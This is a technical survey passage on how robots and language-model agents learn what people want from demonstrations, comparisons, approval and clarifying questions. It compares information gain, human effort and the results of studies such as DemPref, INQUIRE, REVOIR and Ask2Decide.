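All of these can be seen as choices from a set of alternatives. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed this view, and extended it to behaviour that people may not think of as teaching, such as pushing a robot away or turning it off. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, use it to compare kinds of teaching by the information gain of the best question each one allows:

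Φᵢ(ω, s) = H(ω) − min over q in Qᵢ(ω, s) of [average of H(ω | c) over the answers c in Cᵢ(q)]

Here ω stands for the unknown reward weights, s for the current situation and H for entropy. Qᵢ is the set of questions that teaching of type i allows, and Cᵢ(q) is the set of possible answers to question q. If the coffee robot has 20 feasible paths, it can ask for a demonstration in only one way, and the answer can be any of the 20 paths. It can also ask for approval of any of the 20 paths, or for a choice between any of 190 pairs. Each of these questions has two possible answers.

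The formula also needs a rule for what each answer implies. Robots usually take a demonstration as evidence that the path is the best available. A choice between two paths implies only that the chosen one is better than the other, so the robot can learn from two bad paths and may outperform its teacher. Approval is harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which trainers' feedback reflected both what the agent had just done and what they expected it to do next.

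### Why real answers carry less

An answer or demonstration cannot give the robot more information about the weights than its remaining uncertainty about them. If the robot is choosing between three equally likely sets of weights, the limit is log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits, however many paths the person could have demonstrated. Human error lowers the gain further.

Suppose that, of the coffee robot's 20 paths, path A scores 2 for distance from the laptop and 0 for distance from the person, path B scores the reverse, and path C is a good compromise that scores 1.5 on both. The other 17 are clumsy paths that score 0.5 on both. The robot has equal belief in the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). For demonstrations, the chance of each path is proportional to exp(β × reward). For approval, the person has a standard of 1:

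chance of approval = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward − 1)))

The table shows the information gain, in bits, from the best question of each kind.

| | Ceiling | Unreliable person (β = 1) | Reliable person (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of one path | 1 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Choice between two paths | 1 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Demonstration | 4.3 | 0.07 | 1.54 |

A reliable person's demonstration nearly determines the weights. An unreliable person demonstrates one of the clumsy paths about 68% of the time, whatever they want, so the robot learns very little. A comparison can leave out the clumsy paths. Approval has the same maximum information gain as a comparison, but here an unreliable person's approval provides less information, because path A differs less from the person's standard than from path B. The example also assumes that the standard is available to the robot, which it usually won't be.

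Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated grid worlds. Demonstrations were the most informative kind of teaching when people were reliable, and comparisons were more informative when they were not, even when demonstrations and comparisons had the same β. Real people are unlikely to have the same β for both. In a study with seven people, the researchers made the controls for demonstrations slippery, but the participants still compared paths almost perfectly.

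If the robot always starts from the same place, a careful person's second demonstration will look much like the first and add little. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, give this as one reason for a robot to switch to another kind of question. Comparisons stay informative for longer, because the robot can choose a pair that isolates whatever is still unclear. Bıyık and colleagues describe demonstrations as coarse, high-level information and comparisons as a way to settle the details.

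### Effort and confidence

People often assume that comparing two behaviours is easier than demonstrating one. Koppol and colleagues tested this with 144 people recruited online. Half worked on a lunar lander, which had to land upright between two flags, and half on photo captions. Everyone tried four kinds of teaching, with five questions for each.

In the lander task, people flew the lander with the keyboard, rated a video of a landing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two videos, or used a slider to select the best part of a video. In the caption task, they typed a caption, approved or rejected a caption, chose between two captions, or marked the parts of the photograph that best justified a caption.

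Koppol and colleagues call approval and disapproval "categorizing", and use "evaluating" for corrections and for critiques of parts of a run. Their main finding, that "evaluating" takes the most effort and is the least usable, therefore applies to tasks such as selecting the best part of a video, not to the simple approval that a TAMER agent learns from.

In the lander task, choosing between two videos took significantly longer than flying the lander or giving a thumbs-up, and people were less confident in their answers. They rated comparisons as more effortful than approval, but not significantly more so than demonstrations. In the caption task, comparisons took no longer than approval or typing, but people were again less confident in them.

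People did not always prefer the quickest method. For the lander, they ranked flying it themselves first and comparisons second, ahead of approval. For captions, they ranked approval first, then comparisons, then typing a caption. Selecting parts of a video or photograph came last in both tasks.

Koppol and colleagues expected teaching to become harder as the number of possible responses grew. Demonstrations allow by far the most responses, yet they were among the easiest. The researchers suggest this is because people flying a lander don't consider every possible flight. The time each method takes may depend more on how much people have to watch, since a comparison involves two videos and a demonstration involves none.

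The study also measured mental load by having people press a key whenever a circle turned pink. In the lander task, they reacted more slowly while flying than while giving approval, perhaps because their hands were busy. In the caption task, they reacted fastest while marking parts of the photograph, which they had rated hardest. These results make the measure hard to interpret. No agent learned from the answers, so the study can't show whether the slower, less confident comparisons were also less accurate.

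*Asking Smarter Questions*, from October 2026, reports a larger advantage for comparisons. It compared the workload ratings of its 12 participants with those of 12 different people who had guided a robot arm by hand in an earlier study by Merker and colleagues. In both groups, the robot had named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations.

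Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physical demand accounted for about two thirds of the difference, and without that item the averages were 20.1 and 22.7. The groups were so small that the true difference in overall workload could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points in favour of demonstrations to 18 in favour of comparisons, so the result doesn't show that the two methods are equally demanding. The amount of teaching also differed, since people rated their workload after 20 comparisons or six demonstrations.

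The two studies are compatible, mainly because they used very different controls. Moving a robot arm by hand takes physical effort, while pressing keys to fly a lander takes almost none. The term "demonstration" covers many kinds of control, and *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) reports separate ratings of mental and physical demand for hand guidance, a joystick and gestures.

In the October study, the robot also told people in a sentence what to look at when comparing. Without that sentence, the workload of comparisons rose to about 25, slightly above that of hand-guided demonstrations. People comparing lunar landings had no such help and had to judge each landing as a whole. The studies also used different measures, with one recording time and confidence and the other comparing workload ratings. Together they suggest that comparisons reliably save physical effort when the alternative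 is moving a robot by hand, but may not save much mental effort.

Designers have no standard way to combine all this into one number. Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned a cost of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to approval. Those values might suit a heavy robot arm, but they don't fit the lunar lander, where people spent more time on comparisons than on demonstrations.

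### Skill and typical errors

One of the first direct comparisons of feedback and demonstrations was a pilot study by Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011), *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*. Sixteen computer science students taught agents two simple tasks: keeping a pole upright by moving a cart left and right, and getting a car with a weak engine up a hill. Each student taught by feedback, using TAMER, and by demonstration. Both kinds of agent generalised the same way, from the most similar situations the student had taught.

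Demonstrations led to better agents in both tasks. The researchers had expected this, because a demonstrator supplies the right action directly, while a trainer can only judge what the agent does. Many students would also have known similar controls from video games. But the researchers also expected feedback to have advantages, such as using the same two buttons for any task.

The gap between feedback and demonstrations seemed to depend on how prepared the trainers were. When students gave feedback after demonstrating the task, it worked about as well as demonstrations that came second. Feedback also came much closer to matching demonstrations in an earlier experiment with better-prepared trainers. However, in the pole task, 14 of the 16 students gave feedback first, so the effect of order is very uncertain. The researchers also changed the instructions partway through and did not test for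 statistical significance. The study is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence that demonstrations are better.

One of those hypotheses is that trainers should be able to do a task, or at least see someone do it well, before they judge it. This conflicts with the idea that judging takes less skill than doing. The car, for example, has to roll back and forth to build up speed, and a trainer who doesn't know this may disapprove when it correctly drives away from the goal. A person comparing two very short clips of the car could make the same mistake. Comparing complete runs is safer, because the person can see which car reached the top.

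Each kind of teaching also has its own typical errors. Koppol and colleagues cite earlier findings that people give too much positive feedback and that their ratings shift over time. Comparisons don't require a fixed standard, but people making them still make slips and overlook features, as described earlier. Errors in demonstrations come from awkward controls and neglected features.

Cui and colleagues note that demonstrators who know a learner is watching sometimes also act suboptimally on purpose, to convey more information. The coffee robot's owner might carry the cup on an exaggerated detour around the laptop to show that the laptop matters. A robot that treats this as the owner's ideal path will learn to make far too wide a detour.

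### Which kind of teaching produces better agents

Researchers can use simulations to test many kinds of teaching on the same tasks. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving. The six were scores from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description, in which the simulated person judged a group of similar situations as a whole or compared two such groups.

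Across the environments, other kinds of teaching matched or beat comparisons. Descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. When the researchers added errors, rewards learned from scores and comparisons lost more accuracy than those learned from descriptions. Metz and colleagues conclude that comparisons do not deserve their reputation as the best kind of feedback.

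That conclusion is reasonable for the number of answers an agent needs, but the simulation did not account for the effort of giving them. Each dataset contained 10,000 clips or groups of situations. People needed roughly 12 seconds per comparison on a standard comparison screen, so 10,000 comparisons would take about 33 hours. Hardly anyone would give 10,000 demonstrations. The descriptions came from a program that grouped similar situations and averaged their true rewards, and the researchers acknowledge that collecting such descriptions from people would be difficult.

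Another reason to judge a method by the behaviour it produces is that the accuracy of the learned reward did not reliably predict how well the agent performed. For a simulated humanoid, rewards learned from demonstrations had a low correlation with the true reward, but the agent performed almost as well as an expert. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was high, but the agent performed poorly.

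In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) mapped what each kind of simulated teaching left unclear in a grid world. Demonstrations left the agent confident about the demonstrated route but uncertain about most other places. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but sometimes gave a high reward to places the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about its surroundings. Commands to stop showed the agent what to avoid but not what to do instead.

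No single kind of feedback was best in all six environments. The researchers scaled performance so that 0 meant acting at random and 100 meant matching an agent trained on the true reward. In a grid world with few rewards, one demonstration was enough for a score of 95. Ratings reached 100 in a pole-balancing task. Comparisons alone did moderately well, which the researchers attribute to the large number of comparisons needed.

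Demonstrations also did the most harm when they were faulty. In two grid worlds, Baur and colleagues trained agents on all four kinds of teaching at once and corrupted one kind at a time. Corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops reduced performance by at most 10%, but demonstrations that were much noisier than the agent assumed reduced it by 50–62%. This matches the coffee example, where a demonstration was worth the most from a reliable person and the least from an unreliable one.

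### What the agent must already be able to do

A robot can learn from a demonstration before it has any ability at the task. It has to record the movement and relate it to its own body, which is easy if the person guides the robot by hand. If it learns a reward instead of copying the movement, it also needs a way to find the behaviour that reward favours.

Evaluative feedback requires an agent that acts and sometimes does something worth approving. If an untrained lander crashes every time, a trainer who judges each landing will always disapprove. The agent can soon predict this, so the feedback gives it no new information. Comparisons can still help at this stage because one crash may be less bad than another.

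To ask for a comparison, an agent has to produce two behaviours that differ in a useful way, and showing them can be dangerous. *Asking Smarter Questions* used simulated paths in its user study because a real arm could not safely carry out arbitrary ones. A safety filter would have removed the dangerous paths, but people would then have seen only acceptable behaviour. The paper cites work in which rewards learned from such data were too high for behaviour that people reject. A robot that asks for comparisons therefore often needs a simulator or recordings, while a robot that asks for demonstrations does not have to show anyone a bad path.

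### Where uncertainty highlighting fits

Uncertainty highlighting, such as a red light or a glance, comes from the agent, so unlike feedback or a demonstration, it contains no information about what the person wants. Its value depends on the approval, choice or demonstration the person gives next.

Cui and colleagues note that the kind of teaching shapes an agent's data by determining the form of people's answers and affecting how well people give them. Highlighting affects how well people answer, so researchers can measure its value by comparing what an agent learns from the same kind of teaching with and without the display. An increase in answers alone would not show that the display helps, since the Tetris trainers gave much more feedback with no detectable benefit.

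Highlighting may help most with demonstrations, because a demonstrator usually can't see what the agent has learned, while a trainer who gives feedback can. In Knox and colleagues' study, agents taught by demonstration did no better on their own than the students had done while demonstrating, and in the car task the agents consistently did much worse. The students couldn't see this while they were teaching. A comparison question already reveals something about the agent, and highlighting can also show which difference to look at.

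| | Evaluative feedback | Preference query | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most information per answer | 1 bit for approval or disapproval, 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10 | 1 bit for a pair, log₂(N!) for a ranking of N options | log₂ of the number of feasible paths |
| Human effort | Quick to give, but the person has to keep watching | Little physical effort, but at least two behaviours to view | Light with familiar keys, physically demanding with a hand-guided arm |
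| Skill required | Knowing what good behaviour looks like | Telling which behaviour is better | Doing the task with the controls available |
| Typical errors | Too much approval, standards that shift | Slips on close pairs, overlooked features | Clumsy movements, neglected features, deliberate exaggeration |
| What the agent must already be able to do | Act, and sometimes do something worth approving | Produce behaviours that differ in a useful way and show them safely | Record the movement and relate it to its own body |
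| What uncertainty highlighting can change | Which actions the person responds to | Which differences the person considers | Which examples the person chooses to give |

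## Combining questions with other teaching

A person can combine different kinds of teaching. The coffee robot's owner could guide the arm across the table once and then answer a few questions. The demonstration would quickly rule out many possible weights, and the answers could settle what it left unclear. Bıyık and colleagues built a method called DemPref around this order.

### From a demonstration to questions

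DemPref starts by turning the demonstration into a prior. For each possible set of weights, the robot computes

new belief ∝ old belief × exp(trust × reward of the demonstration under those weights)

Trust is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. The robot adds up the rewards of multiple demonstrations. This is a shortcut because it doesn't compare the demonstrated paths with others the person could have shown.

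Suppose the owner demonstrates a path that scores 2 for distance from the laptop and 1 for distance from the person, and trust is 1. The robot then asks about path A, which scores 2 and 0, and path B, which scores 0 and 2. It starts with equal belief in three sets of weights.

| Weights (laptop, person) | Reward of the demonstration | Belief after the demonstration | Belief if the owner then picks A | Belief if the owner then picks B |
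|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.404 | 0.596 | 0.120 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.149 | 0.030 | 0.325 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 2.1 | 0.447 | 0.374 | 0.555 |

The demonstration makes it unlikely that the owner cares only about the person, but it barely separates the other two possibilities. The question does.

DemPref chooses its questions by information gain, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot choosing questions this way should collect demonstrations first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but a question can provide more if the robot already has the demonstration, because the robot can aim the question at what is still unclear.

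The proof assumes that the person would give the same demonstration early or late. But a robot that names the feature it is uncertain about, like the one Merker and colleagues built, is designed to change the next demonstration, so a late demonstration could be more useful than an early one.

Bıyık and colleagues combined one demonstration with 15 questions in four simulated tasks, and putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more. A robot with one demonstration and 10 questions learned as much as a robot with no demonstration did from 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a lunar lander task and 20 with a simulated Fetch arm.

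More demonstrations did not always help. With the Fetch arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to give with this arm, and that several poor ones make the robot confident in the wrong weights. In the coffee example, three copies of the same demonstration would cut the belief in (0, 1) to 2%. If the owner had those weights but steered badly, the robot would have to use its questions to correct a strong mistaken belief. The edited prior in *Asking Smarter Questions* is meant to prevent this by keeping only what the robot learned well from the demonstrations.

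DemPref does not work out when to switch from demonstrations to questions. The designer decides how many demonstrations to collect. Its stopping rule, mentioned earlier, weighs a question's information gain against its cost, which can vary from one question to another. In one test, Bıyık and colleagues made questions cheaper if the two paths differed mainly in one feature, since people may find those easier to interpret:

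cost = constant − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference

A pair that differs by 0.8 on one feature and 0.1 on the other has a penalty 0.7 lower than a pair that differs by 0.5 on both. The robot therefore keeps asking clear questions after it has stopped asking confusing ones.

### The study with people

Fifteen people taught a real Fetch arm to reach a goal without hitting a block, while keeping its hand low. Each person used two methods. In the first, they steered the arm through five demonstrations by keyboard, and the robot learned only from those. In the second, DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. Bıyık and colleagues chose these amounts because a simulated learner did about equally well with each. The robot then trained in simulation on each learned reward and performed the task in a new layout.

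People judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref for future teaching, and both results were statistically significant. But they did not rate it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled with the keyboard. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes in total, and several people complained about the wait. One also found it hard to tell what the questions were meant to find out.

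This study chose questions by volume removal. Information gain would probably have made them easier to answer, but no quicker to generate.

The robot that learned only from demonstrations did surprisingly badly and often did not even reach for the goal. It had put too much weight on avoiding the block. This did no harm in the layout where people taught it, but the block was closer to the robot in one of the test layouts. Since nobody taught the robot by questions alone, the study cannot show how much the single demonstration contributed to DemPref's success.

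### Letting the robot choose the kind of teaching

Fitzgerald and colleagues do away with the fixed order. Before each request, their system, INQUIRE, considers four kinds of teaching: a demonstration, a correction (in which the person changes a path the robot has just shown), a choice between two paths, and approval or disapproval of one path. It finds the most informative request of each kind and then computes

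score = information gain / log(cost)

The robot makes whichever request has the highest score. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the burden of each kind of request by hand, from 20 for a demonstration down to 5 for approval, but only as an example. They expect designers to choose values that reflect the time or effort each kind takes in a particular task.

Because the score uses the logarithm of cost, a demonstration that costs four times as much as approval needs only about 1.9 times the information to get the same score. The unit of cost also changes how the scores compare. The table uses the information gains for the reliable person in the previous section, and its last column multiplies every cost by ten, as if the designer had counted in smaller units.

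| | Information gain (bits) | Cost | Score | Score with costs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.88 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Comparison | 0.89 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Demonstration | 1.54 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The robot asks for approval with the original costs but for a demonstration with the larger ones, even though the relative costs are the same. Measuring costs in seconds rather than minutes could therefore change what the robot asks for.

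Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE in four simulated tasks, with 20 requests each and an error-free simulated teacher. When all kinds of teaching were assumed to take equal effort, the robot asked for one demonstration and then almost only for comparisons in the three tasks that allowed demonstrations. This is DemPref's order, but no designer imposed it. In the fourth task, the robot asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. With the hand-set effort values, it asked for approval more often.

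Averaged over the tasks, INQUIRE learned more accurate weights and behaved better than DemPref or any agent limited to one kind of teaching. Its lead was clearest when every request started from the same situation, where a second demonstration adds almost nothing. But the DemPref agent in this comparison had to begin with three demonstrations and chose its questions by volume removal. An agent that began with one demonstration and chose questions by information gain might have done nearly as well as INQUIRE.

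INQUIRE also assumes that people are equally reliable at every kind of teaching. In the thesis *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, Callaghan (2023), one of INQUIRE's developers, points out that the consequences of a mistake depend on the kind of teaching. A clumsy demonstration may still complete the task, but someone who disapproves by mistake tells the robot the opposite of what they meant. Callaghan suggests a separate rationality coefficient for each kind of teaching. Without separate coefficients, a robot could keep asking for demonstrations from someone who is bad at giving them.

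### How the form of the reward affects the choice

Callaghan's thesis also tests whether the form of the reward changes what a robot asks for. The simplest of the three forms has only a weight for each feature, so the robot can learn that more distance from the laptop is better, but not that 30 cm is about right. The second adds an ideal value for each feature. The third gives separate weights to a low, a middle and a high value. The agents chose among the same four kinds of teaching by information gain, ignoring effort.

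In a simulated task of arranging pizza toppings, an agent that learned only weights asked mostly for demonstrations, while one that also learned ideal values started with demonstrations and then moved on to comparisons. The designer's choice of reward form therefore affects how much work the robot asks of its teacher.

The simulated teachers could also have any of the three forms of reward, and agents usually learned best from a teacher whose form matched their own. With six features, in eight of the nine combinations of teacher and agent, asking only for demonstrations worked at least as well as choosing among all four kinds. This is a poor result for active choice, though these teachers gave excellent demonstrations and never tired.

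Eleven people then taught the first two agents, which made ten requests in each session. In a lunar lander task, the agent with only weights improved quickly while it was mostly asking for corrections. It then switched to comparisons because it estimated that they would be more informative, but its performance got worse. Callaghan suspects that people's choices between flights were hard to learn from. The agents also had to choose from 2,200 stored flights, because generating new ones took minutes, and this restriction hurt their performance in simulation as well.

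### When more answers make the robot worse

Even honest, careful answers can mislead a robot that has no feature for what the person cares about. Suppose the laptop and its owner are at opposite ends of a small table, so moving the cup farther from one brings it closer to the other. The owner wants the cup kept away from both, but cares more about their own distance from it, which the robot has no feature for. After a demonstration, the robot assigns an 80% probability to the owner wanting the cup far from the laptop and 20% to the owner wanting it close.

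The robot now offers two paths whose distances from the laptop differ by 1 on its scale. The owner picks the path farther from themselves, which is also closer to the laptop. If the robot considers only laptop weights of 1 and −1, and β is 1, its belief that the owner wants the laptop protected falls to 60%. After two more answers like this, it falls to 17%, so the robot would have done better to stop after the demonstration.

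Mehta and Losey tested this problem in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They simulated 500 people teaching a real robot arm, each giving one demonstration and then answering ten preference queries. The simulated people cared to different degrees about the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above the table. DemPref learned well with all three features, but when the researchers removed one, its behaviour got worse as it received more answers, because it treated those answers as information about the other two.

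The remedy that Mehta and Losey propose is to learn the reward from scratch with a small ensemble of neural networks, which take the positions of the arm and the objects as input instead of a list of features. Every kind of teaching becomes a comparison:

- A demonstration should score higher than slightly altered copies of itself.
- A correction should score higher than the piece of motion it replaced, and higher than altered copies of the correction.
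- A path the person chose should score higher than the one they rejected. The robot does not compare it with altered copies, because the better of two paths may still be bad.

The networks train on all these comparisons together, using the same Bradley-Terry formula and penalty as before. The robot can then choose preference queries for which the networks confidently predict different answers.

This method ended up with better behaviour than DemPref when one feature was missing, but DemPref did better when all the features were available, because it did not have to discover what mattered. DemPref therefore suits designers who are confident in their list of features. Other designers could let the person teach the missing feature, as the earlier method FERL does. In tests with demonstrations and corrections, however, FERL did worse than the neural networks when a feature was missing, even with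 ten extra demonstrations of that feature.

Fifteen people also taught the arm from scratch, giving each method six pieces of teaching. The new method used two demonstrations, two corrections and two preference queries. People rated it a better learner than three alternatives, including one that combined two demonstrations with four preference queries. As in the DemPref study, they did not find it significantly easier to use.

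A network can respond to the laptop's lid only if the robot's input shows whether the lid is open. The method also assumes that a person's demonstration is better than similar paths. In Mehta and Losey's example, a person can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short. That person could still recognise a complete path when comparing two. Mehta and Losey suggest that robots might learn which kinds of teaching are biased for a given person.

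### Mixed teaching for larger robot models

Many newer robots start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an overview based on a 2025 talk, Bıyık notes that adapting such a model to a new task usually takes hundreds of demonstrations by remote control. Comparisons are easier to give, but people might have to give even more of them.

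*NORA-1.5* (2025) leaves people out of the preference stage. Its model learns in the usual order, first from recorded robot data and then from preferences, but the preferences come from computed rewards, based partly on a world model that predicts what the robot will see after an action. This makes preference data easy to produce, but the robot cannot learn from it whether a particular owner minds having coffee carried over their laptop.

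Bıyık describes systems that let people teach robots with less effort. In one of them, HAND, a person films their hand doing the task. The system tracks the hand's path, finds similar movements in recordings of the robot, and trains the robot's model further on those recorded movements. In tests on a real robot arm, the robot could learn a long task from one video in under four minutes, and recording a video was about five times faster than demonstrating the task by remote control.

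ReWiND lets a person describe the task in words. It learns to judge a robot's progress from video, using a few demonstrations of other tasks. The researchers play part of a demonstration backwards as an example of failure, so that a robot picking up a cup seems to drop it. After an hour of practice on a real two-armed robot, the pretrained models' success had improved fivefold.

Another system, MILE, learns while the robot is already at work, from the moments when a person takes over. It assumes that people step in when they expect their own action to be better than the robot's by more than the effort of intervening:

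chance of stepping in = Φ(value of the person's action − value expected from the robot − effort)

Φ converts the result into a probability, with 0 giving 50% and 1 giving 84%. Suppose the coffee robot's owner could steer the cup along a path worth 3, and stepping in takes an effort of 1. The owner steps in 84% of the time if they expect the robot's path to be worth 1, but only 31% of the time if they expect it to be worth 2.5. When the owner does nothing, the robot can therefore infer that its path was probably acceptable, provided the owner was watching the cup.

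## Language-model agents that ask and mark doubt

A robot that learns reward weights can ask about the laptop's lid only if a designer has listed the lid as a feature, but an agent built on a language model can ask in plain words whether it matters that the laptop is open. Researchers call this a clarifying question, meaning one that asks for information missing from a request.

### What changes when the agent can ask in words

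A language-model agent writes a few candidate questions and picks the best, because it can't score every possible sentence the way a robot can score every pair of paths on a short list. If none of the candidates mentions the lid, the agent won't ask about it, even though it could have.

The agent's belief is also harder to inspect. A reward learner stores a probability for each set of weights. What a language model has inferred about its user is held in the conversation and the network's internal numbers, so designers can't measure its uncertainty by counting samples. To get something like a belief, they prompt the model to list what the user might mean and rate each possibility.

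A language model reads a person's answer as part of the conversation and can act on it at once, without the weight update that a reward learner makes. But the answer may guide only the current task, and unless the system stores it, the agent may ask the same question again in a later one.

### Choosing a question nobody has listed

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that represents its beliefs about a user's intention as sentences. In one test, a language model wrote five possible intentions behind a request, scored how well each fitted the conversation, and then wrote five candidate questions. For each question, REVOIR draws an intention according to the scores, simulates the answer a user with that intention would give, updates the scores, and estimates how good its response would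 then be. It asks the best question only if the expected result, minus the burden of reading and answering, is better than that of acting immediately.

Like the rule that Myers and colleagues used for a simulated car, this can favour a different question from the one information gain would favour. Suppose an assistant booking a flight thinks there is a 50% chance that the user wants a window seat and a 20% chance that they must arrive before noon. The wrong seat loses 1 point, arriving too late loses 10, and taking an early flight unnecessarily loses 3.

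| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected loss without asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window or aisle? | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Must you arrive before noon? | 0.72 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If each question takes 1 point from the user, the assistant should ask about the arrival time and guess the seat. Ranking the two questions by information gain would put the seat question first.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that used information gain and another that asked questions until its uncertainty had fallen far enough. On ambiguous factual questions, both answered about as well as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when it had examples from other users. A model trained specifically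 to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many.

REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because a correction provides information too. Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off well. They generally asked fewer questions when given more time to reason, apparently because they used the time to improve their answer. All the users in these tests were simulated. REVOIR also shares the weakness of looking only one question ahead.

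*CLAIM* (2026) chooses a question without writing out intentions. Several language models answer the request before and after a simulated reply to a candidate question, and a program groups their answers by meaning. The best question is the one that most reduces the spread of answers.

All this simulation takes time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead train a small language model to produce good questions directly. During training, the researchers know the user's true goal, and they reward a question by how much the exchange helps the model predict that goal:

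reward = average log-probability of the goal's words after the answer − the same average before the question

If the average rises from −2.0 to −1.5, the reward is 0.5, which means a typical word of the goal has become about 1.65 times as likely. If the model asks nothing, the reward is 0.

Deng and colleagues tested this model as a helper for an agent that handled retail and airline requests. With vague instructions and no questions, the agent completed 15.4% of the tasks. With an untrained helper that stepped in 4.2 times per task, it completed 14.9%. After training with the information-based reward, the helper stepped in 1.3 times per task, and the agent completed 17.8%. When the helper was instead trained on another language model's opinion of its questions, the agent completed only 13.2%, so questions that look good are not necessarily useful. The information-based reward improved completion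 slightly, but more than four fifths of the tasks still failed.

### Interviews that end in written rules

An agent that will work for the same person for months can ask about their preferences in advance. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes an interviewer called CLIPR. It starts with example requests and the possible responses to each, but does not know which responses the person prefers. A language model looks for differences between the responses that the conversation has not yet settled, such as a drink's temperature or sweetness, and asks about them. It stops when it judges that it could write down the person's preferences or reaches a limit on questions.

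CLIPR then writes a short numbered list of rules, which a language model reads before each later decision. Nobody has to retrain the model, and a different model can use the same list. The person can also read the list, which helps because the rules may be wrong. In an excerpt from the user study, one person wanted no caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR wrote a rule against caffeine after lunch, which would wrongly forbid coffee between noon and 2 pm for someone who eats at noon.

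CLIPR can also revise its rules as it works. The person accepts each decision or names the one they wanted. If accuracy drops well below its usual level, CLIPR may ask another question and draft new rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old ones on recent decisions, so one confusing answer can't overwrite rules that work. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay the same. If the person's taste changed, the older decisions in this check could count against the right new rule.

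On three sets of ambiguous requests, CLIPR chose the preferred response 83%, 48% and 67% of the time. GATE, an earlier method that also interviews people but keeps the transcript instead of writing rules, did so 64%, 34% and 60% of the time. The rules probably explain part of the difference, but CLIPR also received corrections as it worked. On the first set, putting example requests with their correct answers in the prompt worked almost as well as CLIPR. Participants in a 30-person study found that CLIPR took less effort than a method that needed continual feedback.

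### Finding the facts that change a plan

Agents sometimes need to ask about current facts, such as a truck that broke down this morning, as well as preferences. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents find out such facts before they make a plan. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several facts that the records lack and answers the agent's questions.

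The researchers use a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a precisely stated problem, to work out how much each fact matters. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if it is unworkable. The value of a fact is then

smallest value, over all plans, of [the larger of the plan's loss if the fact holds and its loss if it doesn't]

If the same plan is best whatever the answer, the value of asking is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask. In a sweet-making task, for example, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged.

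In a task about shared rides, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, but the records allow 11:40. This fact is worth 0.353 to an agent that knows only the records, so even the safest plan could be 35% worse than the best one. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which seems just as important but never changes the best plan. Tang and colleagues included many facts like this, so an agent can't score well on this measure by asking about everything. The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's return time is worth only 0.007 to an agent that has learned all the other facts.

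| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 8.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Decisive facts learned before the first plan | 52% | 39% | 43% | 3% |
| Look-alike facts learned before the first plan | 41% | 32% | 38% | 0% |
| First plans that were unworkable | 58% | 79% | 81% | 98% |
| Final plans that were unworkable | 42% | 44% | 44% | 58% |

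When the agents had all the facts from the start, only 5–28% of their first plans were unworkable. They could therefore solve most of the problems, but they did not find out the facts they needed when they had to ask. The three models that regularly asked questions learned decisive facts only slightly more often than look-alikes. This small difference disappeared on the 17 tasks in the main group of larger problems, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

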